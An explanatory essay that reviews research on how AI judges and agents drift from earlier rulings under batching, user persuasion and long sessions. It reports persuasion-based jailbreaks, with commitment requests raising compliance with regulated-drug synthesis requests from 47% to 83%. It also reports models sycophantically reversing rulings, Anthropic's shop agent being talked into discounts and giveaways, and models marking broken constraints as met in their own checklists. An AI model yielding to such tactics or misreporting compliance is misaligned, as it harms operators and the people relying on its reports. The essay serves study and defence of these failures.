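The models weren't told that the earlier scores were random, and following a careful judge's score would be reasonable. A test on 441 marketing messages with human labels is more troubling. An older classifier had sorted the messages into compliant, borderline or prohibited, and had got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. On the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers supplied a wrong label.

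Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict worked only on some tasks. With this warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. On the summarization text, the warning barely changed the drop in score, and asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

A model's earlier scores can also influence its later ones within a single answer. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries on four qualities in one output. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. GPT-4 might have failed to tell the two qualities apart. But when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rated coherence after the other three qualities instead of before them, its agreement with the experts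 fell from 0.40 to 0.37. Both models are now far out of date, although developers still ask AI judges for several scores at once.

### When rulings pull together and when they push apart

These experiments found influence in both directions. Some rulings moved towards earlier ones (assimilation), as when GPT-4.1 repeated a wrong label, while others moved away (contrast), as when Gemini became less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting another. The same hospital refund could therefore lead the clerk to repeat its last answer and grant a refund for the work trip, or to refuse more readily because a work trip seems a weak reason compared with a hospital stay.

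One possible explanation is that models tend to repeat a ruling when the earlier case seems to pose the same question, and otherwise judge the new case by comparison with the earlier one. Assimilation appeared when the earlier verdict was about the same text. It also appeared in the look-alike experiments, where an earlier ruling had much more influence if the two cases resembled each other. Contrast appeared among different proposals in random order. According to Temkit's description, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) also found that models judged later documents more strictly after seeing good ones first.

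This is conjecture, because the experiments differ in their models, tasks and wording as well as in how similar the cases were, and none of them turned one effect into the other by changing the similarity alone. Both effects could also occur in the same session, with the model repeating its earlier ruling when a case closely matches a previous one and judging other cases by comparison with earlier ones.

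Temkit offers a different explanation, that models follow earlier verdicts when those verdicts agree with the right answer and resist them otherwise. But a general shift towards "yes" would produce the same pattern. When the right answer is "yes", a model with this shift would appear to follow a history of "yes" verdicts and resist a history of "no" verdicts.

Neither effect generally makes rulings more correct. Contrast can stop one mistaken refund from leading to the next, but it can also lead the AI to deny a deserving customer a refund because the previous claim was stronger.

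### A fresh context for each case

The surest way to stop cases from influencing each other is to give each one a fresh context. Xie and Alanwar and Temkit both recommend this for important decisions. Each case record should also leave out any earlier score or label that isn't meant as evidence.

Xie and Alanwar show that an operator can still cache the instructions when using separate contexts, although Temkit warns that separate contexts cost more because they prevent caching. The provider stores its processing of the text that opens every request and charges much less to reuse it. This text contains the rule but no earlier cases, so reusing it doesn't carry precedents from one case to the next.

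Let S be the length of the shared instructions, L the length of an item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Each case then costs cS + L in a fresh context with cached instructions, S/k + L in an ordinary batch, and cS/k + L in a batch that also uses the cache. With instructions of 5,000 tokens, items of 200, batches of 25 and cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, this gives:

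| Method | Cost per case, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|
| Fresh context, no cache | 5,200 |
| Fresh context, cached instructions | 700 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | 400 |
| Batch of 25, cached instructions | 220 |

Caching makes isolation far cheaper, but in this example isolation still costs just over three times as much as the cheapest batch. The comparison depends on batch size, since an uncached batch of five would cost 1,200 tokens per case, more than a fresh context with a cache. If an operator runs the model on its own machines, reusing the instructions adds almost nothing to the cost, and isolation costs about the same as the cheapest batch.

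These figures exclude the model's output and the one-time charge for storing the instructions. The shared text must also come before the item in every prompt. Commercial providers cache this text only above a minimum length, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so a shop's rule might be too short to cache.

An operator who cannot isolate every case could isolate those the model is least certain about, as Temkit suggests. This would miss many of the changed verdicts, because confident verdicts also changed between batches. Where batching is unavoidable, Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting two comparisons that need no human labels: how many decisions differ between two random batches, and how many differ from those the model makes when it judges each case alone.

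Isolation can also reduce consistency, since clerks that never see each other's rulings may interpret "comparable emergency" differently. If the shop decides that a burst pipe qualifies, it can add that rule to the shared instructions for every customer, regardless of who came first.

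## Can people lead or argue an AI away from its earlier rulings?

A customer who wants a refund on a coat returned 41 days after delivery can try to sway the clerk in two ways. They might first ask the clerk to waive a small postage fee, which the rule allows, and then use that as a precedent when they bring up the coat. Or they might ask about the coat at once and, when the clerk refuses, argue for a reversal.

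### A small request before a large one

The first approach, which psychologists call foot-in-the-door, is to get someone to agree to a small request so that they are more likely to agree to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, tested it on housewives in Palo Alto, California. A caller asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through the cupboards and list the household products. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those the caller had never contacted before.

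Two more groups tested whether the earlier contact was enough by itself. In one, the women agreed to answer the questions but the caller never asked them, and 33% agreed to the visit. In the other, where the women only heard a description of the survey, 28% agreed. With 36 women in each group, neither figure is clearly different from 22%. Doing the small favour seems to have made most of the difference.

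In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign about careful driving in the front garden. Only 17% of residents agreed if nobody had approached them before, but 76% agreed if a different person had asked them two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Just under half agreed in each of the groups whose first request had concerned a different cause, a different kind of favour, or both.

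Later research found much weaker effects. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or one in the wrong direction. The claim in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* that the technique often doubles or triples agreement fits the famous experiments better than the typical one.

The same chapter explains the effect by self-perception. People infer their attitudes from what they have freely done, so someone who has done a small favour comes to see themselves as helpful. Another explanation is that people want to stay consistent with an earlier commitment. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Requests* adds that the commitment may be to the person asking or to a particular cause. An early experiment, *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, found that the effect was the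 same whether or not both requests concerned the same issue. That fits a general change in self-image better than loyalty to one cause.

### Requests that models should refuse

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested foot-in-the-door and six other persuasion principles on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three small models that reason before they answer. They asked for help making regulated drugs, a request the models should refuse. Each principle had a persuasive prompt and a neutral one, and the researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, drug, principle and prompt, 126,000 in all.

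Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. The largest rise came under commitment, where the model first granted an easier, related request.

| Principle | Compliance, neutral prompt | Compliance, persuasive prompt | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
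| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (limited time) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the prompts' wording. For example, when the same models received neutral prompts about the same drugs, without the principle being tested, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%.

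The percentages are also a poor guide to how often these models give dangerous help in general. After a pilot, the researchers chose drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which left room for persuasion to work. They also counted partial answers, such as one that described some of the steps but left out exact measurements (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). Another model graded the answers, and its grades correlated fairly well (about 0.73) with those of two human raters.

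The effect was larger in an earlier study of one older model. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The commitment technique raised it from 10% to 100%.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, takes the weaker effect in 2026 as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. When the researchers added more insults and drugs to the 2025 study, the average rise in compliance fell from 39 points to 28, even though the model was the same. The researchers also suggest that the insult was an easier request than the drugs, but that can't explain much of the weaker effect, because compliance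 in 2025 rose almost equally for the drug (38 points) and the insult (39 points).

Some of the newer models' resistance comes from noticing the tactic. Meincke and colleagues report that the models sometimes remarked on flattery in their reasoning, and two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a persuasion attempt. This could cause a different error in a refund queue, where the model might mistake a customer who mentions a real deadline, or thanks the clerk sincerely, for someone trying a trick.

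### What the commitment result leaves open

Freedman and Fraser had a group of women who heard about the survey without doing the favour. The commitment test on models has no equivalent group. Its neutral version is the final request alone, so it differs from the persuasive version in several ways at once. The persuasive version adds an earlier conversation, on a related subject, in which the model wrote a helpful answer.

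The model might comply more because it is keeping to something like a commitment, because the related subject makes the conversation look like ordinary technical work, or because it copies its last answer, as Tian and colleagues found small models doing with look-alike cases. The human foot-in-the-door effect is also an imperfect guide. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* lists the same person making both requests as a condition in which the technique fails, but here the same user makes both, one straight after the other, and the effect is large.

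The reciprocity results suggest that a model's own helpful answer may matter more in getting it to comply than related material in its context. Judging by the published example, the user in both reciprocity prompts supplied an answer to an easier related request, so the model had not written it. If related material were enough to make a model comply, compliance should have been high, but it was 24% and 31%, well below the 47% for the bare request. However, the wording of the prompts also differed, and wording alone changed compliance a great deal.

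A proper test would change one part of the first exchange at a time. The model could grant an unrelated request, refuse the related one, or read someone else's answer to it. If compliance rose only after the model itself had granted the related request, familiarity with the topic could not explain the rise. Commitment and copying would still be hard to tell apart, since both predict that the model will repeat what it just did.

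An operator may not need to know which it is, because judging the last request again in a fresh context would remove the influence of the first exchange either way. It would not reduce the 47% compliance that the models showed without that exchange.

### Arguing with a ruling already made

Once an AI has ruled against someone, that person has to persuade it to change its mind. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Suttle and Lillis treated neither outcome as wrong, since competent judges had disagreed.

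Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide the cases from the facts and the central legal question. They then gave it an argument for the side it had ruled against, either in a new prompt that included the facts but did not mention its earlier decision, or as the user's reply in the original conversation. They expected a model to be more likely to keep its decision when that decision was still in the conversation.

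The table shows how often models changed sides. Where a model came in two versions, it gives the one that reasoned more.

| Model | Changed sides, earlier decision hidden | Changed sides, earlier decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano | 70% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 74% | 46% |
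| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 78% |

As expected, the GPT, DeepSeek and larger Qwen models moved less when they could see their earlier ruling. The Claude models moved far more. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models pick up when developers train them to be helpful.

However, two things change between the columns. In the second set-up, the model sees its own decision, which might make it more likely to keep that decision, and a user's objection, which might make it more likely to change it. The results show only the combined effect, so a visible ruling could steady a Claude model as much as a GPT model if nobody objected.

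GPT-5.1 wrote the arguments in both set-ups, so the comparison is still useful to an operator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides 11% of the time when it weighed an argument as part of the case, and 55% of the time when the user raised one as an objection. Most of the changes therefore came from the form of the conversation rather than the argument's legal content.

### When both sides can speak

Courts hear both parties, so Suttle and Lillis also ran contests between AI advocates. Four models of different ability wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 judge models or settings read one argument from each side before deciding. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the arguments.

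A judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates is how far their win rates are from one half. If the two meet in n cases and win m₁ and m₂ of them, it equals |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, which is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Over all pairs, the judges' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. For each judge's most lopsided pair, the better advocate won between 63% and 90% of the time.

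The advocates were AI models, so this applies directly to refunds. A customer who has a good model write the complaint could do better than one who has the same claim but uses a worse model or has no help. Suttle and Lillis say that how much of this influence to accept is a political question, because it affects how a justice system treats people who argue less well.

A judge can have a low score without having sound views of its own. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had among the lowest scores in the contests, but it changed sides 82% of the time when it was given only one side's argument and could not see its earlier decision. It seems to have been bad at telling good arguments from bad ones, so opposing arguments roughly cancelled out.

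Its rulings also depended on who spoke first. When the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, 58% of its decisions changed, compared with 11% to 38% for the other judges. Some of this is sampling noise. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in about nine runs out of ten, and that much variation could by itself account for the 11% of its decisions that changed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would differ in at most 6% of cases, while swapping the order changed 18% of its decisions.

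The contests also reduced the pull towards agreeing with the user, since two parties were asking for opposite things. A refund clerk normally hears only the customer. The shop could add its own side of common disputes to the context, so that the clerk has both sides. Nobody in these studies tested this on refunds, and a badly written defence of the shop could lose to a well-written complaint.

### Five turns of debate

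In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play a user in five-turn conversations with 13 AI assistants, in Brazilian Portuguese. The conversations covered 38 topics, from the death penalty to homeopathy. In some, the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in others the user argued a side without asking. A separate model then labelled the assistant's stance as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or refusing to engage. These labels describe opinions rather than rulings on cases, but the experiment shows what happens to a stated position over repeated exchanges.

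In a sample of 289 conversations, only 31.5% kept the same label through all five turns. The assistants were less changeable than that figure suggests, because the two most common changes were from neutral to agreeing and from neutral to disagreeing. In these cases, an assistant that first said it had no opinion was led to give one, rather than to reverse one it had already given.

Nogueira and colleagues picked 200 cases in which an assistant had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, then had a new user argue for the opposite side. The assistant ended on the new user's side in 71% of cases when Opus 4.6 played that user, and in about 59% when two weaker models did. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because two runs with identical settings gave the same final label only 79% of the time.

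When the user argued instead of asking for an opinion, Llama 4 Maverick took whichever side the user took on 95% of topics, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 8%. Haiku, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 were also the least likely to change position, doing so in 6% to 27% of cases no matter which model argued with them. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that training can make a model hold its position.

But the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned its legal rulings in 75% of cases when a user objected. The studies differ in language, subject and length, so there are many possible reasons for the different results. For example, a model may have firm views on the death penalty and none on a close appeal about planning law. Whatever the reason, a shop could not rely on a test of political opinions to predict whether its AI clerk will stand by a refusal.

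### Good reasons and mere insistence

A clerk that never changed its rulings would avoid all of this, but it would also be unable to correct its mistakes. If it refused the coat because it misread the delivery date, and the customer then sends the courier's receipt, it should change its ruling. Fair procedure requires a decision-maker to hear from the people affected, and Suttle and Lillis point out that a hearing is worthless if nothing said in it could alter the result. They think a judge who always sides with the most recent argument is equally bad. The law-of-the-case doctrine strikes a similar balance in court.

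The better advocates won more often, which suggests that the quality of advocacy affects the models' rulings. To find the source of this advantage, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, which should have helped if legal content influenced the judges. The better-informed advocate won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin, and only one result was statistically significant on its own.

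Two law graduates only partly agreed with the model judges about which arguments were persuasive. The graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did, but neither rated GPT-4o the weakest advocate, as the models consistently did. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

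As judges, all four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more separate points, which won between 55% and 59% of the time. With Gemini 3 Pro, that side won only 43% to 45% of the time. A customer who adds extra reasons to a complaint might therefore help their case with one AI judge and hurt it with another, even though the underlying claim is the same.

The debate experiment suggests that it takes little skill to move a model. The strongest arguer dislodged 71% of held positions and the weakest 59%, so most of the effect did not depend on having the best arguments. When the assistant had started out neutral, the gap was smaller (84% against 77%). Nogueira and colleagues also cite Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models reversed their evaluations after a user pushed back, even though the same models judged both arguments correctly when they saw them side by side.

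These experiments suggest that insistence causes much of the change in rulings, but none of them measured its effect directly. That would require one user who objects without giving a reason and another who gives a long but irrelevant one. A sound clerk would change its ruling in response to the courier's receipt, but not in response to either of those objections. The cases would also need right answers. Suttle and Lillis chose disputes that had none, so they can show that a model changed its ruling but not whether the new ruling was better.

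### A shop that kept giving discounts

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop for about a month, as described in *Project Vend*, published in June 2025. The shop was a small fridge of snacks in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic told the model, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit. Claudius set prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack.

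Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes. It then let many other people reduce their quoted prices based on those discounts, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic does not reproduce these conversations, so it is unclear how many customers cited an earlier discount and how many just asked for a lower price.

One employee asked why the shop offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

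Customers seem to have talked Claudius out of its decision to end discounts, but it may instead have lost track of the decision. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius kept notes, and Anthropic lists memory among the experiment's substantial problems. If the decision was no longer in the context, no customer had to argue against it. Anthropic guesses that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests.

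Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions. It sometimes agreed to requests for lower prices, but it ignored some sound business advice. When a customer pointed out that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero that was free in the staff fridge next to the shop, Claudius kept selling it.

This single case shows that the behaviour can happen outside a designed experiment, with real goods and unscripted customers. It can't show how often it would happen elsewhere, especially since the customers worked at an AI company and, by Anthropic's account, immediately tried to make the model misbehave. It also can't show that the first discounts caused the later ones, because nobody reran the month without them.

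Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a shop that the company moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 and gave better tools. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. After these changes, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

The chief executive turned down over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many as it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though the shop gave up all the revenue from a sale with either one and only part of it with a discount. The shop would have seemed much stricter if only discounts were counted. Anthropic notes that the executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

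The two agents in the later shop could also be persuaded, both by good reasons and by unsupported claims. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. The chief executive then rightly cancelled the plan. Another time, Claudius believed a staff member who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

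Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Better prompts also helped reduce the unwise discounts. But the company changed the model, the tools and the instructions without a clean break between the two phases, and its staff were growing tired of asking for deals. The fall in discounts therefore cannot be traced to any one of these factors.

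## Does the standard change as a session grows longer?

Even if no customer tries to sway the clerk, its 200th ruling of the day may follow a different standard from its first. As the session continues, the context gets longer, past rulings accumulate, and more of them are wrong. Any of these changes could affect the next ruling, and each needs a different remedy. Trimming customers' messages would shorten the context but leave the old rulings in place. Correcting the wrong rulings would remove the errors, but the clerk would still have just as much text in its context.

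### Planting errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of past errors from the other effects of a longer session. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make every later answer wrong.

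Nearly all the models managed a single step almost perfectly. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best of the seven in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate rose as the session went on, although even a small, constant rate could make a mistake that likely over 15 turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of turns and past answers stayed the same, so only the errors could explain a difference. When the whole history was correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But even these large models did worse as the share of errors in the history increased.

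Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In their explanation, models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of mistakes, that may be another mistake. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

A running total has one right answer, so this experiment measures reliability rather than leniency. A clerk affected in the same way might wrongly grant more refunds and wrongly refuse more, without its standard becoming more lenient or more strict.

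### More text, and fewer of the model's own answers

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) added text without adding answers, to separate the amount of text from the number of past answers, which planting errors doesn't do. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time, with its own replies fed back to it. For each record it had to add two numbers, write how many records it had processed so far, and say whether it had seen the record's code before.

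The model never lost count in 20 runs without added passages, but it lost count in all 20 when an irrelevant passage preceded each new record. The passages hardly affected its addition. A shorter passage that listed the codes already seen disrupted the count even more, so the amount of text was not the only cause.

Recognising old codes is the closest of these tasks to recognising a precedent, and it got harder late in the session even without any added text. The rate of first errors rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model sometimes missed a code it had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier. It also claimed to have seen codes that were new, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. A clerk with this problem might treat a new claim as one it had already decided.

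The opposite approach is to keep the user's messages and remove the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples in which an error in an earlier reply carried over into later ones when the model could see its earlier replies, but not when the researchers removed them. Some of these examples came from GPT-5.2, so the problem isn't limited to small models. But the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

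### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the effect?

When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, past errors no longer affected accuracy at turn 100, which was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of past errors. The reasoning models might have been unaffected because reinforcement learning made them less likely to continue a pattern, or because they worked out each turn without using earlier answers, as their written reasoning suggests.

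Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, show that reasoning is not a general cure. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced accuracy as follows:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in context |
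|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The drops for the two strongest models could be chance because there were so few problems, and on some other competitions they had no drop. The open models' losses were much larger and recurred on science, code and puzzle tasks. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new answers were also structured more like the wrong solution than answers they wrote without seeing it.

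Qwen3 models appear in both experiments, so the choice of model alone can't explain the different results, but the difference in task probably can. In the running total, an old mistake concerns a different word and has no bearing on the new one, so a model that reasons can ignore it. When the mistake is a wrong solution to the same problem, the model has to engage with it. This suggests that the clerk's reasoning may protect the next customer from an earlier mistake better than it protects a customer whose own case the clerk is reconsidering.

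The wrong solutions mostly came from other models. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revising its own answers, whereas taking a majority vote among independent answers made it more accurate.

Good performance without errors in the context is also an imperfect sign that a model will resist them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared success on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier mistakes by the assistant. The correlation between the two was about 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

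### Why agents imitate their own replies

Wan and colleagues looked for the cause of this imitation in attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They found a diagonal pattern in which a model writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, gave extra weight to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the session grew, the total weight on its own replies rose, while the weight on the user's messages stayed about the same. They call this tendency conversational inertia. The attention patterns fit the repetitive behaviour that the researchers saw in agents, but they don't prove on their own that the model copies.

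They tried two remedies. One is to clear the history periodically. Whenever it reaches 12 rounds, the system drops all but the latest round. The other is a training method called Context Preference Learning. At each step, the model proposes one action after reading the full history and another after reading only recent rounds, and it is then trained to favour the second. Nobody has to label either action as right or wrong, because the method assumes that the one from the shorter history is less affected by inertia.

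The table shows average scores on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping and games.

| Model | Full history | Cleared periodically | Cleared, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 71.1 | Not trained |

Clearing the history helped all three, but training did almost nothing for Llama. The largest gain from clearing was in the maze, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 39 to 83. An agent in a maze fails if it keeps repeating the same move, so imitation hurts performance more in these tasks than it would in a refund queue. Clearing also removes what other people wrote, so the improvement doesn't come only from hiding the model's replies.

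Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied conversations in which the user adds or corrects information over several turns, similar to a customer who first gives the wrong delivery date and then sends the courier's receipt. GPT-4o classified the failures and attributed over 70% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, to the model's earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn. That share is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once.

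Their remedy uses the model's own ability to answer a complete question as a standard for its answers in conversation. They merge everything the user said into one prompt and calculate how probable the untrained model would find the new answer if it had read only that prompt. If the answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the anchor reward is:

Rₛ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The total reward is R = Rᵥ + αRₛ, where Rᵥ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight α is small enough that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

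This training raised the average accuracy of four small models across mathematics and code by 10 to 14 percentage points. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on code rose from 37% to 55%, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Much of the gain came simply from practising on conversations, since the same training without the anchor did only 2 to 5 points worse on average. The anchor is more useful when nobody can check the answers. In one test, training on Rₛ alone worked about as well as training on both rewards.

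For rulings, that version would train a clerk to make the same decisions in a long conversation as in a fresh context, including any mistaken ones.

### Restating a rule while breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models that drift from a rule have lost track of it. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each of which set five to eight firm constraints, such as a resource limit, and listed moves the proposal must not make. Over six turns, the user asked for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel or adding another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the constraints. The brief was still in the context, so this tested whether the model could find and reproduce the constraints, not whether it could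 remember them.

All the models restated the constraints accurately once Kruthof gave Gemini 3.1 Pro enough room to finish its answers. The table gives the share of conversations whose final proposal still stretched or broke a constraint, according to two AI judges. It also gives the change in the average score for respecting the constraints, on a 0 to 4 scale, compared with a proposal written in a single turn.

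| Model | Change in score (Opus 4.6 judging) | Knew but broke or stretched a constraint (Opus 4.6 judging) | The same (GPT-5.4 judging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.01 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.05 | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.17 | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.30 | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.64 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.37 | 76.3% | 96.1% |
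| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.70 | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The percentages measure how often the final proposal fell short, not how much the conversation changed it. Flash-Lite, for instance, already fell short on the first turn in 42% of conversations. The change in score is a better measure of drift, and it is close to zero for both GPT models. The two judges differed widely in strictness but agreed closely on how much scores fell under pressure.

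Opus classified most of the failures as stretched constraints rather than clear violations. Human raters were harsher, finding at least one outright violation in 8% of single-turn proposals and 37% of those written under pressure.

The number of turns was not the main cause. When the user wrote only "Continue" each time, scores were about a third of a point higher than under pressure. The result was therefore partly due to the user's influence, but the user never asked the model to drop a constraint. The model dropped constraints while trying to meet other requests.

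An auditor could not rely on the models' own reports of compliance either. In the cases Kruthof examined where a proposal departed from a constraint, the model usually listed that constraint in its closing checklist, almost always marked it as met, and never marked it as broken. A clerk may therefore quote the 30-day limit correctly at the end of the day even if it has been ignoring the limit since the morning.

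### Steady decline or a stable level?

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. They might weaken a little with every turn, or weaken early and then stay at a lower level. An operator needs to know which, because a steady decline makes every extra hour riskier, while a model whose standard drops early and then holds will do no worse after 200 cases than after 20.

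Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue for a stable level. They measure drift as the divergence D between the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens and those that GPT-4.1 gives in the same conversation. D is 0 if the two models' probabilities are identical. Their process model is:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + η − δ

Here g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence D, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any reminder of the original goal. They estimate where the process settles by fitting a straight line, a + bD, to the change from one turn to the next. The equilibrium is D = −a/b, where the average change is zero.

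In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed constraints, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted values were a = 29.202 and b = −1.432, so the equilibrium divergence is 29.202 / 1.432, or about 20.4. If the divergence starts at 10, it changes by 29.202 − 14.32 = 14.9 on the next turn and reaches 24.9. It then falls by 6.4 to 18.5 and rises to 21.2 on the turn after that. Each change overshoots the equilibrium by less than the one before, so the divergence settles near 20.4.

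The fit supports the idea that drift doesn't keep growing, at least over eight turns, but it is weaker evidence that something pulls the model back. If the divergence simply varied at random around a fixed average, b would be about −1, roughly the value found for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1.

A stable level can also be bad. For example, a clerk could settle into granting every work-trip request. The equilibrium measures how far a model is from GPT-4.1, not how often it breaks the constraints.

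Each of the two patterns also appears in other experiments. Kruthof had Opus score every turn for two models. Under pressure, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals that fell short rose from 42% on the first turn to 79% on the second, but only to 87% by the fifth. In Temkit's study, the effect of earlier verdicts was about as large after 5 turns as after 50. However, the running total and Qwen3-8B's recognition of old codes got steadily worse.

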